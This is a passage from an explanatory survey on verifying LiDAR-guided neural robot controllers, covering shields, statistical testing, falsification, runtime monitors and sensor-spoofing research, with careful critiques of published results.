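Corsi and colleagues use these methods in FEARL, a 2026 design in which a small, verifiable network makes the final decision for a large vision-language model. The large model turns the camera image and an instruction such as "go to the red circle" into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1, which the small network combines with the LiDAR scan. The verifier allows these numbers to take any values in that range, in case the large model misinterprets the scene.

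In the indoor tests, a wheeled robot had 11 rays, 18° apart across the front, and could turn left, turn right or drive about 6 cm forward. Five rules forbid certain commands when particular groups of rays read at most 20 cm:

| Short rays | Forbidden commands |
|---|---|
| 1–3 (left) | turn left, forward |
| 4–5 (front left) | turn left, forward |
| 5–7 (front) | forward |
| 7–8 (front right) | turn right, forward |
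| 9–11 (right) | turn right, forward |

A rule applies only if all rays in its group are short, so a table leg that only the middle ray hits triggers no rule. The rules are also not realizable, because when the robot squarely faces a flat wall 16 cm away, rays 4, 5, 7 and 8 are all short and the rules forbid all three commands. The robot can reach this position by driving forward from 22 cm, where no rule applies. A shield for these rules therefore needs a fallback, such as standing still.

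Corsi and colleagues tested two large models in simulation, one they built themselves and one based on SmolVLA, an existing model for robots. They then tried a version without an overhead camera on a physical robot:

| | Own model | SmolVLA | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified share of inputs | 78.9% | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| Success without shield | 73.1% | 80.1% | 61.1% |
| Success with shield | 71.3% | 68.2% | 61.1% |
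| Violations without shield | 1.3% | 2.7% | 27.8% |
| Violations with shield | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps in which the shield intervened | 0.12% | 1.13% | 7.8% |

The shield removed all observed violations in simulation, but it lowered the SmolVLA robot's success rate by 12 percentage points, far more than the 2.7% of runs that had violations without it. This robot also had the larger certified share, so a large certified share does not ensure that the shield rarely interferes with the task.

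If all combinations of readings from 0 to 3 m count equally, fewer than 1% of them trigger any of the five rules. Even a network that ignored the LiDAR would obey the rules on the other 99%, so the certified share does not measure how safely the robot drives. Because so few combinations trigger a rule, most of the 21.1% left uncertified for the first model must be safe too, but ε-ProVe had not cut the boxes finely enough to separate them from the violations.

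### How strong FEARL's guarantee is

FEARL uses ε-ProVe without a full verifier afterwards, so its certificate is statistical. Corsi and colleagues derive a limit on how often the shielded robot breaks a rule:

violation rate ≤ ρ · d · μ

Here ρ is the largest share of the certified inputs that may break a rule, μ is the certified share of all inputs, and d measures how strongly the robot's inputs concentrate in any one region. If the robot met all inputs equally often, d would be 1, and with ρ = 0.5% and μ = 78.9% the robot would break a rule in at most 0.4% of steps.

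A real robot's inputs are far more concentrated. In a fixed room, the possible scans form a surface with no volume in the 11-dimensional space of readings. All of them could lie in the 0.5% that sampling may have missed. In that case d is infinite, and the formula gives no limit. A full proof for each certified box would remove this problem because it would leave no exceptions.

For the physical robot, the statistical guarantee is also weaker than stated. Corsi and colleagues reduced the number of samples per box from 3,500 to 100 and report 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified inputs break a rule. But if 0.5% of the inputs in a box break a rule, 100 samples will include none of them about 61% of the time. The confidence is therefore only 39% for one box and lower for many boxes together. Reaching 97.6% for one box would take about 745 samples.

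The physical tests took place in an area of about 2.5 m by 1.8 m. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. Without it, the robot reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs (five of 18). The shield seems to help, but 18 runs without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

In the other seven shielded runs, the robot neither collided nor reached its goal. None of the five rules covers reaching the goal. Each applies only to a single scan and a single command, so a robot that turned left and right forever in the middle of the room would satisfy all five.

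## What can simulation show when a proof is out of reach?

Simulation avoids the growth in cases that makes proofs hard, because each run follows only one starting state. For example, a simulator could easily compute all the racing car's LiDAR rays. Engineers can use simulated runs to search for a failure, or sample runs at random to estimate how often failures happen.

### Searching for a failure

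Falsification searches for a run that violates a requirement. For STL formulas, the usual guide is the robustness value ρ, which is negative when a run violates the formula. The algorithm repeatedly simulates a run, computes ρ, and changes the start or the disturbances to seek a lower ρ. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this requires only the system's inputs and outputs, so the system can be a black box.

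Most search methods do not use derivatives. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that the minimums and maximums in ρ, together with a complicated simulator, generally make ρ non-smooth, with many local minima.

For example, suppose the robot turns in place at the centre of the room at the rate ω = −0.5 sin θ. It must again satisfy φ, which requires it to keep clear of the walls for 30 s and, within 20 s, to begin facing the door for 5 s.

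The robot stays 2 m from the nearest wall, so only the heading half can fail. Its heading error never grows, so the best 5 s hold is the last one allowed, from 20 s to 25 s. The value of the heading half is therefore 5° minus the heading error at 20 s.

A simple search starts at a heading of 73° with a step of 40°. It simulates the headings one step to either side and moves to the better one if that lowers ρ. If neither lowers ρ, it halves the step.

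| Best start so far | Step | ρ | Runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73° | – | 4.996° | 1 |
| 113° | 40° | 4.992° | 3 |
| 153° | 40° | 4.978° | 4 |
| 193° | 40° | 4.954° | 5 |
| 173° | 20° | 4.915° | 8 |
| 183° | 10° | 4.801° | 10 |
| 178° | 5° | 4.702° | 12 |
| 180.5° | 2.5° | 3.81° | 14 |
| 179.875° | 0.625° | 0.23° | 18 |
| 180.031° | 0.156° | −13.9° | 22 |

The last start is a counterexample because the robot is still 18.9° away from the goal after 20 s. Only about one heading in 1,500 fails, so random testing would need about 1,500 runs on average to find a failure, while the search took 22.

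The search succeeds because ρ falls slightly even far from the failure. If the simulator rounded ρ to a tenth of a degree, the first three runs would all have ρ = 5.0° and the search would stay at 73°. Searches also get stuck this way in practice. *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals* (2024) describes a test of CMA-ES, a popular derivative-free method, on a specification with a known violation. Only 12 of 50 searches had found the violation after 2,500 simulations, because small changes to the input usually left ρ unchanged.

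A search can also choose the disturbances. Suppose the compass may be off by up to 1°. If the error always makes it read exactly 180°, the robot never turns, and every run that starts within 1° of that heading fails. These starts make up 1/180 of all headings. A search can look for this error pattern, which random errors would almost never follow for 20 s.

When each run takes a lot of time or computation, the search can use a model that takes less. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a learned model of the system and also runs experiments on the system itself.

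A counterexample proves that the simulated robot can violate its specification. If the search finds none, the robot may still violate it. The search does not even show that violations are rare, because the algorithm did not pick its runs at random.

### How much clean runs show

Random runs do allow such a conclusion. As with ε-ProVe's samples, n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of runs fails. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which this probability is 5%:

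p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

If none of n simulated runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This approximation is too rough for ten runs, where it gives 30%. With 3,000 runs, a single failure raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%. Three million runs of 30 s each would take a physical robot almost three years without a break.

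Physical tests are therefore much smaller. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials with a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal. The robot's safety rate was 99.2%, compared with 99.1% in simulation. If the 99.2% is a share of trials, four were unsafe, and the true rate of unsafe trials could be as high as 1.8%.

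A bound on the failure rate does not show whether the robot succeeds from a particular start. For the rule ω = −0.5 sin θ, a test of 3,000 random headings has about a 14% chance of missing all the bad ones. The tester would then correctly conclude that at most 0.1% of headings fail, since the true share is 0.07%, but would be wrong to claim that the robot succeeds from every heading. Prebet and colleagues' second car network passed all 1,000 braking tests, which bounds its failure rate in such situations at 0.3% but does not rule out the crashes that the verifier found.

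### What the bound assumes

The bound applies only if the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in actual use. Suppose the robot's charging dock is on the wall opposite the door and the robot enters it nose first, so that after charging it always faces almost directly away from the door. If its heading is evenly spread within 1° of that direction, it fails about 12% of the time, even though it may have passed 3,000 tests with random headings.

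If a tester picks ten rooms at random and simulates 300 runs in each without a failure, the robot could still fail every time in up to 26% of rooms. The sample contains only ten rooms, and repeated runs in one room are not independent evidence about the others.

The tester also has to start again after changing the controller. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Whenever a random test reveals a violation, they add it to the training set, retrain and restart the test. A controller passes if they can say with 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. To show this, 459 independent runs without a violation are enough. Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee unless the tester allows for them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing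 a bad controller, the chance of passing at least one in 20 attempts is 18%.

The region of starting states that passed in simulation was 6 times as large for the cart-pole, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor, as the region that could be certified mathematically with a linear model. These are volumes in 4 and 12 dimensions, so the simulated regions were only about 57% wider in each direction on average. Unlike the mathematical certificate, the statistical one allows up to 1% of scenarios to fail.

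Curcio and colleagues sample starting states uniformly from the region, so few of them fall near its centre. In 12 dimensions, an inner region half as wide in every direction contains only 1/4,096 of the volume. A test with a few hundred starting states will probably include none from there, although a hovering quadrotor spends much of its time near the centre.

### Bounding the margin instead of the failure rate

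Conformal prediction uses each run's robustness value, ρ, and so accounts for how close the successful runs came to failing, which a count of failures ignores. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes the method for STL. The tester simulates K independent runs and sorts their values of ρ. With K = 100, the next run's ρ is at least the fifth lowest value with probability at least 95%. If that value is positive, the tester predicts that the next run will satisfy the formula.

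Conformal prediction needs at least 19 runs for a 95% bound, and with exactly 19 the bound is the lowest of their values. The 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole experiment, each with 19 new runs and one more to predict. It therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier rule, which only limits the failure rate to 15% after 19 clean runs. Some batches of 19 happen to give a bound that is too optimistic, and in about one batch in seven, more than 10% of future runs fall below it.

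The survey tests the method on a cart-pole whose network pushes the cart left or right for 228 steps. From 100 runs, it finds on average that ρ is at least 0.113 with 95% probability. This is a comfortable margin, since the pole may lean up to 0.2 radians.

The method again assumes that future runs follow the same distribution as the simulated ones. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, requiring only a limit ε on how far the two distributions differ. One way to measure the difference is total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. With this measure, if 0.1% of simulated runs fail and ε is 2%, at most 2.1% of real runs fail. However, Zhao and colleagues note that ε is often not known exactly in practice.

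One study tests its method on a simulated drone swarm. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), an earlier study that predicts violations while the system is running, uses an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car. None of these experiments involves a small ground robot that steers by LiDAR.

### A racing car with unreliable LiDAR

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies statistics to the F1/10 car in the hallway with the right-angled turn. The car again has 21 LiDAR rays, but each reading now contains random noise. The researchers trained six steering networks of the same type and sizes as those used by Ivanov and colleagues.

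Each controller's risk is measured from −ρ, which is positive when the car comes closer to a wall than allowed. The value-at-risk (VaR) at 90% is the level that −ρ does not exceed in 90% of runs. A VaR of −9 cm means that in 90% of runs the car has at least 9 cm to spare. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of −ρ over the worst 10% of runs, so it also reflects how bad those runs are.

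Cleaveland and colleagues simulated 50,000 runs for each controller with each of three LiDAR models:

- The "noisy" model adds random noise to the correct distances.
- The "dropped rays" model picks five rays at random for each run and drops them, to imitate reflective surfaces that make a LiDAR report far too large a distance.
- The "learned" model is a neural network that generates scans for a given position, trained on data from the real car.

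To allow for chance, they read off VaR slightly further into the tail, at about 91.6% instead of 90%, which gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. The table shows these bounds in centimetres:

| Controller | Noisy | Dropped rays | Learned | Predicted limit for learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 202 |
| 2 | −5.9 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 183 |
| 3 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 11.9 | 157 |
| 4 | −9.1 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 159 |
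| 5 | −6.7 | 4.1 | 8.0 | 94 |
| 6 | −5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 81 |

All six controllers look safe with the noisy model they were trained on but unsafe with the other two. Even the best, controller 6, came at least 5.5 cm too close to a wall in more than 8% of its runs with the learned model. Controller 1 had the lowest VaR with the noisy model and the highest with the learned one, so good results in the training simulator did not identify the best controller.

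The last column comes from a theorem that limits the risk of a real system using runs of a nominal model. If matching runs of the two systems are never more than Δ apart, the real car can come at most Δ closer to a wall than the simulated one. Therefore

risk of the real system ≤ risk of the nominal model + Δ

In this test, the "nominal model" is the model with dropped rays, and the "real system" is the model with learned scans, not the physical car. For all six controllers, the model with learned scans produced steering commands closer to those from real scans than the other two models did. But this comparison covers only the first three seconds of each run, and one controller's commands still differed considerably.

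Cleaveland and colleagues estimated Δ from 5,000 pairs of runs, with both runs in a pair starting from the same state. The largest gap between paired cars was 2.6 m to 2.9 m, depending on the controller. The gap can get this large because one car may hit a wall while the other drives on. A second version of the theorem uses the VaR or CVaR of the gap instead of the largest gap, which gives the smaller limits in the table.

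These limits are still too large to be useful. For controller 6, the limit is 81 cm, while the measured value is 5.5 cm. If the car must stay at least 30 cm from the walls, as in Ivanov and colleagues' study, it touches a wall when −ρ reaches 30 cm, so a limit of 81 cm does not rule out a crash. However, the two controllers with the lowest limits also had the lowest measured risks, so the limits may help to choose between controllers.

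The second version's proof is also incomplete for VaR, because it requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks, which is true of CVaR but not of VaR. For example, if each of two faults occurs in 7% of runs, each has a VaR of zero at the 90% level, but together they may affect 14% of runs and have a positive VaR. The CVaR limits avoid this problem but are even larger. For controller 6, the limit is 1.63 m, while the measured value is 10 cm. Estimating the gap between simulation and the real system also requires runs of the real system, which one could use to measure its risk directly.

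### Judging a TurtleBot by its runs alone

*ROVER*, by Sakano, An, Manocha and Xu, evaluates a robot from its recorded runs without looking at its network. The researchers chose this approach because, they say, regulators often have to certify robots without access to their software. They call it verification, although it proves nothing about runs outside the sample. They acknowledge that the method does not deal with coverage or rare events. It also does not compute a statistical bound. Even if all 100 runs in a test satisfied a rule, the failure rate could still be 3%.

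The robot is a simulated TurtleBot 3 with 24 LiDAR readings that drives to random goals among fixed obstacles. In the study, a "regulator" writes the rules in STL and scores the runs, and a "designer" uses the scores to retrain the robot. There are three rules:

- No sharp turns: if the turn rate exceeds 0.2, it must fall to 0.2 or less within 50 steps and stay there for at least 5 steps.
- Timed completion: the robot must reach the goal within 800 steps.
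- Don't linger: if the robot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must move away again within 50 steps.

None of these rules forbids collisions directly.

Each rule receives three scores based on ρ. The paper defines the total robustness value as a sum over all runs, but the reported numbers are evidently averages. The largest robustness value is, despite its name, the lowest ρ of any run, so it shows the worst failure. The average violation robustness value is the mean ρ of the runs that broke the rule. If the worst failure is much more severe than the average one, the regulator recommends a closer look at rare cases.

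The first robot did badly on all three rules. The designer then added a penalty for abrupt changes in turning, increased the penalty for driving close to obstacles, and trained the robot for a few hundred more episodes. The table shows the results before and after:

| Rule | Runs that satisfied it | Average ρ | Worst ρ | Average ρ of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharp turns | 9% → 36% | −0.01 → −0.005 | −0.03 → −0.03 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
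| Timed completion | 18% → 54% | −0.40 → −0.14 | −1.66 → −0.88 | −0.48 → −0.31 |
| Don't linger | 45% → 67% | 0.02 → 0.1 | −0.23 → −0.22 | −0.14 → −0.13 |

The robot improved on every rule but still broke each one in at least a third of its runs. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the regulator's feedback, because the first robot was deliberately undertrained and the study doesn't include a robot that received the extra training without the new penalties.

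Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8 percentage points across these three rules and three more for a racing game. This average seems to use the 53-point gain for sharp turns given in one caption, but the table gives 27. With 27, the average is 39.5.

They also ran both versions on a physical TurtleBot, at half speed in a 2.5 m by 2.5 m area. Both reached the goal, and the retrained robot took a smoother path, although it turned more often than in simulation. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation for the physical robot, but this equals the gain in simulation, from 9% to 36%. The paper shows only example paths for the physical tests and gives no success rate or number of runs.

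## Does a proof about the model hold for the physical robot?

A proof about the closed loop holds for the physical robot only while the proof's assumptions hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* that the guarantee is void when an assumption fails. The robot may still behave well in that case.

In the room with the door, there are many ways for this to happen:

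| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The map is right | Someone opens the door or leaves a chair in the room | Rays go through the doorway, or hit something that is not on the map |
| The motion model is right | The wheels slip | The robot turns less than the controller commands |
| Commands arrive on time | The computer is busy | Each 0.1 s of delay adds up to 2.2 cm of driving for a TurtleBot and 24 cm for the racing car |
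| Readings are accurate | The LiDAR is a few centimetres off | The robot stops closer to the wall |
| Every ray returns | A ray hits glass or polished metal | The LiDAR reports open space |
| Nothing else moves | A person walks in | At 1.4 m/s, the person covers 14 cm per step |

The presence of people also limits what a specification can require. No controller can guarantee that the robot never touches a person, because the person can walk into it. A more realistic requirement is that the robot has stopped before any contact.

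Some proofs still hold when the robot differs somewhat from the model. Suppose the wheels slip so that the robot turns at only 80% of the commanded rate. In the proof that it turns to the door, the heading error then shrinks by 8% per step instead of 10%. The robot still gets within 5° and stays there, but it may need 5.1 s instead of 4.1 s. The same proof can also hold with a compass error of up to about 2.1°.

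### Twelve networks in a real hallway

Ivanov and colleagues tested their racing-car networks on a physical car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the proof. Each of the 12 networks with 21 rays drove the car in 20 seven-second runs, ten with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker condition than the 0.3 m distance required in the proof.

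The networks were trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, a later variant of DDPG designed for more stable training. The "pieces" column gives the width of the starting pieces that the Verisig proof required.

| Network | Units per layer | Pieces | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG 1 | 64 | 0.2 cm | 9 | 0 |
| DDPG 2 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 2 |
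| DDPG 3 | 64 | no proof | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 4 | 128 | 0.2 cm | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG 5 | 128 | 0.2 cm | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG 6 | 128 | no proof | 9 | 0 |
| TD3 1 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 8 | 9 |
| TD3 2 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 3 | 64 | 0.5 cm | 10 | 9 |
| TD3 4 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |
| TD3 5 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 5 |
| TD3 6 | 128 | 0.5 cm | 9 | 9 |

In total, 109 of 120 runs were safe with the surfaces covered and 72 of 120 with them uncovered. The study's preprint gives 76 safe runs for the uncovered hallway, because it lists nine instead of five for the network TD3 5. A later study that reused the recordings also gives 90% for this network, so the five in the published version may be a misprint.

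The crashes came from faulty LiDAR readings. When a laser beam hits a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away without returning to the sensor, which then reports its maximum range, here 5 m. This reading looks like a gap in the wall, and the network may steer the robot into it. Covering the surfaces removed most of these faults, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to the faults that were left.

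Making five rays near the turn go missing at random reproduced the effect in simulation. DDPG 1 was then safe in 24% of simulated runs, compared with none of ten runs in the uncovered hallway. The corresponding results were 51% and four of ten for DDPG 5, 75% and nine of ten for TD3 1, and 83% and nine of ten for TD3 4.

### What verification predicted

In the covered hallway, the ten networks with a proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without one were safe in 19 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification is "strongly correlated with safe performance" there. Verified networks were usually safe, but the unverified ones did just as well. A missing proof is weak evidence against a network in any case, since only seven of the 12 networks had a proof in the preprint.

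In the uncovered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 64 of 100 runs and the two unverified networks in 8 of 20. Two of the verified networks were safe in only 0 and 2 of their ten runs, while DDPG 3, which was unverified, was safe in 8. The proofs assume that no LiDAR ray goes missing, so these results don't contradict them.

The training algorithm explains the results of the uncovered runs at least as well as the effort needed to verify each network. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to changes in its input. Networks that Verisig could handle in 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 uncovered runs, compared with 20 of 50 for the rest. But the first group includes all six TD3 networks, which were safe in 50 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for the DDPG networks. Among the DDPG networks, the easiest to verify was safe in only two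 of its 10 runs.

With ten runs per network, small differences between networks could be due to chance. Even a network that was safe in all ten runs could have a failure rate of up to 26%. Other physical tests, such as FEARL's 18 shielded runs, are similarly small.

### Putting sensor errors into the proof

One response is to prove the property for imperfect scans as well. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) describes a set-up in which noise changes each measurement before it reaches the controller. The verifier's sets must then include the result of every allowed error.

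The toy controller with three rays shows how this enlarges the set of commands. The robot stands at exactly (5.4, 1) with a heading of 36.9°, where the true scan is 3.75 m to the left, 0.75 m ahead and 1.00 m to the right. If each reading can be off by 5 cm, then

- the front reading lies between 0.70 and 0.80 m, so h₃ lies between 0.20 and 0.30, and the speed v = 0.2 − 0.4·h₃ lies between 0.08 and 0.12 m/s
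- the difference between left and right lies between 2.65 and 2.85 m, so the turn rate ω, which is 0.2 times this difference, lies between 0.53 and 0.57 rad/s

The verifier starts from an exactly known state, but after one step the robot's position is uncertain by about 3 mm in x and 2 mm in y, and its heading by about 0.2°. Each further step adds uncertainty.

A missing ray has a much larger effect. If the LiDAR reports 5 m for any ray that does not return, the possible commands are:

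| Scan | Speed (m/s) | Turn rate (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Each reading off by up to 5 cm | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Any of the three rays missing | 0.10 or 0.20 | −0.25, 0, 0.55 or 0.80 |

The turn rate of −0.25 occurs when only the right ray is missing. The robot then turns right, towards the wall that the ray failed to detect.

When the robot drives straight at the door along the centre line with exact readings, it never gets closer to the wall than 0.5 m. If only the front ray has errors, and it can read up to E metres too long, the robot never gets closer than 0.5 − E metres, so the positions up to x = 5.5 + E form an invariant. With E = 5 cm, the robot stays at least 0.45 m away, and it keeps the required 0.3 m for errors up to E = 20 cm. But if the front ray goes missing when the robot is 0.5 m from the wall, the robot speeds up to 0.2 m/s, breaks the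 0.3 m limit after one second and reaches the wall after 2.5 seconds.

Many noise models, such as the bell curve, have no largest error, so the verifier has to choose a bound. In seven seconds, the racing car takes 70 scans of 21 rays each, or 1,470 readings. If the proof allows errors of up to three standard deviations, about four of these readings will exceed the bound. With a bound of five standard deviations, fewer than one run in a thousand will contain such a reading, but the sets the verifier computes are larger.

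Ivanov and colleagues compared their LiDAR model with scans from a stationary car and found that more than 90% of the non-reflected rays were within 5 cm of the prediction. But if each ray independently had a 90% chance of being that close, all 21 would be within 5 cm in only 11% of scans. However, the larger errors probably came from measuring the car's heading inaccurately, which would affect many rays at once.

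### A proof with missing rays

There are 27,896 ways for at most five of 21 rays to be missing, and the pattern can change at every step, so the number of cases grows quickly. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Waite, Robey and colleagues, avoids this by using a neural network to predict which rays fail at each position and heading. They trained the network on 115 of the real runs in Ivanov and colleagues' hallway. The sensor model sets the rays predicted to fail to 5 m and leaves the others unchanged.

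Simulations with this model reproduced the real results fairly well. Four networks were safe in 80%, 90%, 90% and 0% of the real runs, and in 88%, 92%, 98% and 29% of the simulated runs, respectively.

Waite and colleagues then added a "denoiser", a small network meant to restore the correct scan before it reaches the controller. They proved that, with the denoiser, the car gets round the corner safely from any starting point in a 20 cm wide range. The proof needed 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each, or about 24,600 computing hours in total. Ivanov and colleagues had needed 40 pieces and about 90 hours, on different hardware, for the same controller without missing rays.

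This is the closest anyone has come to a proof for the real hallway, but it has gaps. The proof covers only the missing rays that the model predicts for each state, and the model got the whole pattern right in only 87% of the scans it was trained on, with no separate test data. The controller, TD3 2, was also one of the most reliable without the denoiser, with nine safe runs out of ten. Waite and colleagues left a physical test for later work.

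### Checking the assumptions during a run

A robot can also check while it drives whether the proof still applies. In the room, this is easy when the robot faces the door squarely. The left and right readings must then add up to 4 m, so a reading of 5 m on one side reveals a fault. In general, the robot has to compare its scan with the one the map predicts for its position, which many robots estimate from the same LiDAR.

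Ruchkin and colleagues build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. The simplest way to combine two estimates is to multiply them. They measured how well these estimates predict whether the system meets its requirement, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67 separately and 0.78 together. For an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, they scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately and 0.82 together. These monitors are useful as a warning, but they miss too much to replace the assumptions.

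In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) monitor the requirement directly rather than flagging unusual inputs, because a robot can often cope with such inputs. Their monitor predicts the car's next five states, computes the robustness value and subtracts a safety margin, which it adjusts after each error. They tested it on a simulated version of the racing car with three or five missing rays. With five missing, prediction without a margin caught only 48% of the violations. The full method did better in nearly all of their tests.

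The monitor's guarantee holds only on average. With the settings Lin and colleagues chose, the true robustness value can be below the predicted limit in up to about 20% of the steps in a 200-step run, and those steps could be the ones just before a crash. The monitor also receives the car's exact position and a perfect map, so a real car would need another way to locate itself when its LiDAR fails. A warning also helps only if there is time to react. At ten steps per second, five steps last half a second, in which the racing car travels 1.2 m.

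*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) requires the main controller to provide evidence that its next action is safe, such as a selection of LiDAR points. A small, verified monitor checks this evidence before the car acts. Such a monitor could treat a ray that doesn't return as missing evidence instead of open space, but its check still depends on the accuracy of the points it receives.

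### Training for missing rays

Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a network that could itself cope with missing rays, which would have been a simpler solution. They varied the starting positions and added noise to the readings, both standard ways to prepare a controller for the real world, but a missing ray changes a reading by metres.

A fixed filter, such as one that replaces each reading with the median of itself and its two neighbours, can help a little. If three neighbouring rays should all read about 1 m and the middle one reads 5 m, the filter corrects it to about 1 m. The filter fails if two of the three readings are missing, and it also hides a chair leg that only one ray hits.

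Ivanov and colleagues suggest using networks with memory, which could detect that a wall has suddenly vanished, although memory also makes invariants harder to find. The more recent *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests racing-car controllers under controlled LiDAR faults on a track absent from their training, but only in a simulator.

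### Deliberate interference

Attackers can also deliberately make a LiDAR report false distances. Most of the research concerns the three-dimensional LiDARs on self-driving cars. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) summarises attacks in which lasers aimed at the sensor can add thousands of false points to a scan, enough to imitate a parked car, or remove 90% to 100% of the real points in a sector 10° to 60° wide. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites an attack that can falsify 99% of the points within 83°. According to *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference can also add or remove points, and it can switch some LiDARs off entirely.

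*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but the features also make many attacks harder. They don't help against mirrors, which redirect the sensor's own pulses. In *MirrorDrift* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues used a moving mirror to cause errors of up to 6.03 m in the position a vehicle computed from a modern, protected LiDAR.

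For the robot in the room, removing points threatens safety because a wall can disappear from the scan. An 80° sector contains five or six of 24 evenly spaced rays, and losing about that many caused crashes in the simulated hallway. Adding points mainly threatens liveness. The toy controller stops whenever its front reading is 0.5 m or less, so a false wall at that distance would keep the robot from reaching its goal.

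A proof with bounded noise covers every error within the bound, whether an accident or an attacker causes it. This has some value because small, well-chosen errors can be dangerous. Corsi and colleagues used a verifier to find inputs for which navigation networks with 15 LiDAR readings break a safety rule. The robots collided in 1% to 2% of ordinary test runs, but in 17% to 23% of runs that started near such inputs. The rate was between 1% and 3% near inputs found for a different network, so an attacker would need to know the particular network.

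Some LiDAR errors are much larger than a 5 cm bound. If a wall is 1 m away and the LiDAR reports 5 m, the error is 80 times as large. Widening the bound to cover any reading would leave no useful controller provably safe, as with the robot without a map. Statistical fault models don't solve this either, since an attacker can wait for the moment when hiding a wall does the most harm.

A system that tolerates attacks that remove LiDAR points may not tolerate attacks that add them, or vice versa. Zhang and colleagues tested nine systems that detect vehicles in LiDAR data, and those least affected by removed points tended to be the most vulnerable to added ones.

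*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use false points to mislead a vehicle's LiDAR-based position estimate even indoors, where there are many real features to compare with. Its defence, which checks the estimate against the motion measured by the vehicle's inertial sensors, detected the attacks and reduced the resulting position errors. A proof for such a robot would have to include the inertial sensors, with an error bound that grows for as long as the robot goes without its LiDAR, because small measurement errors add up.
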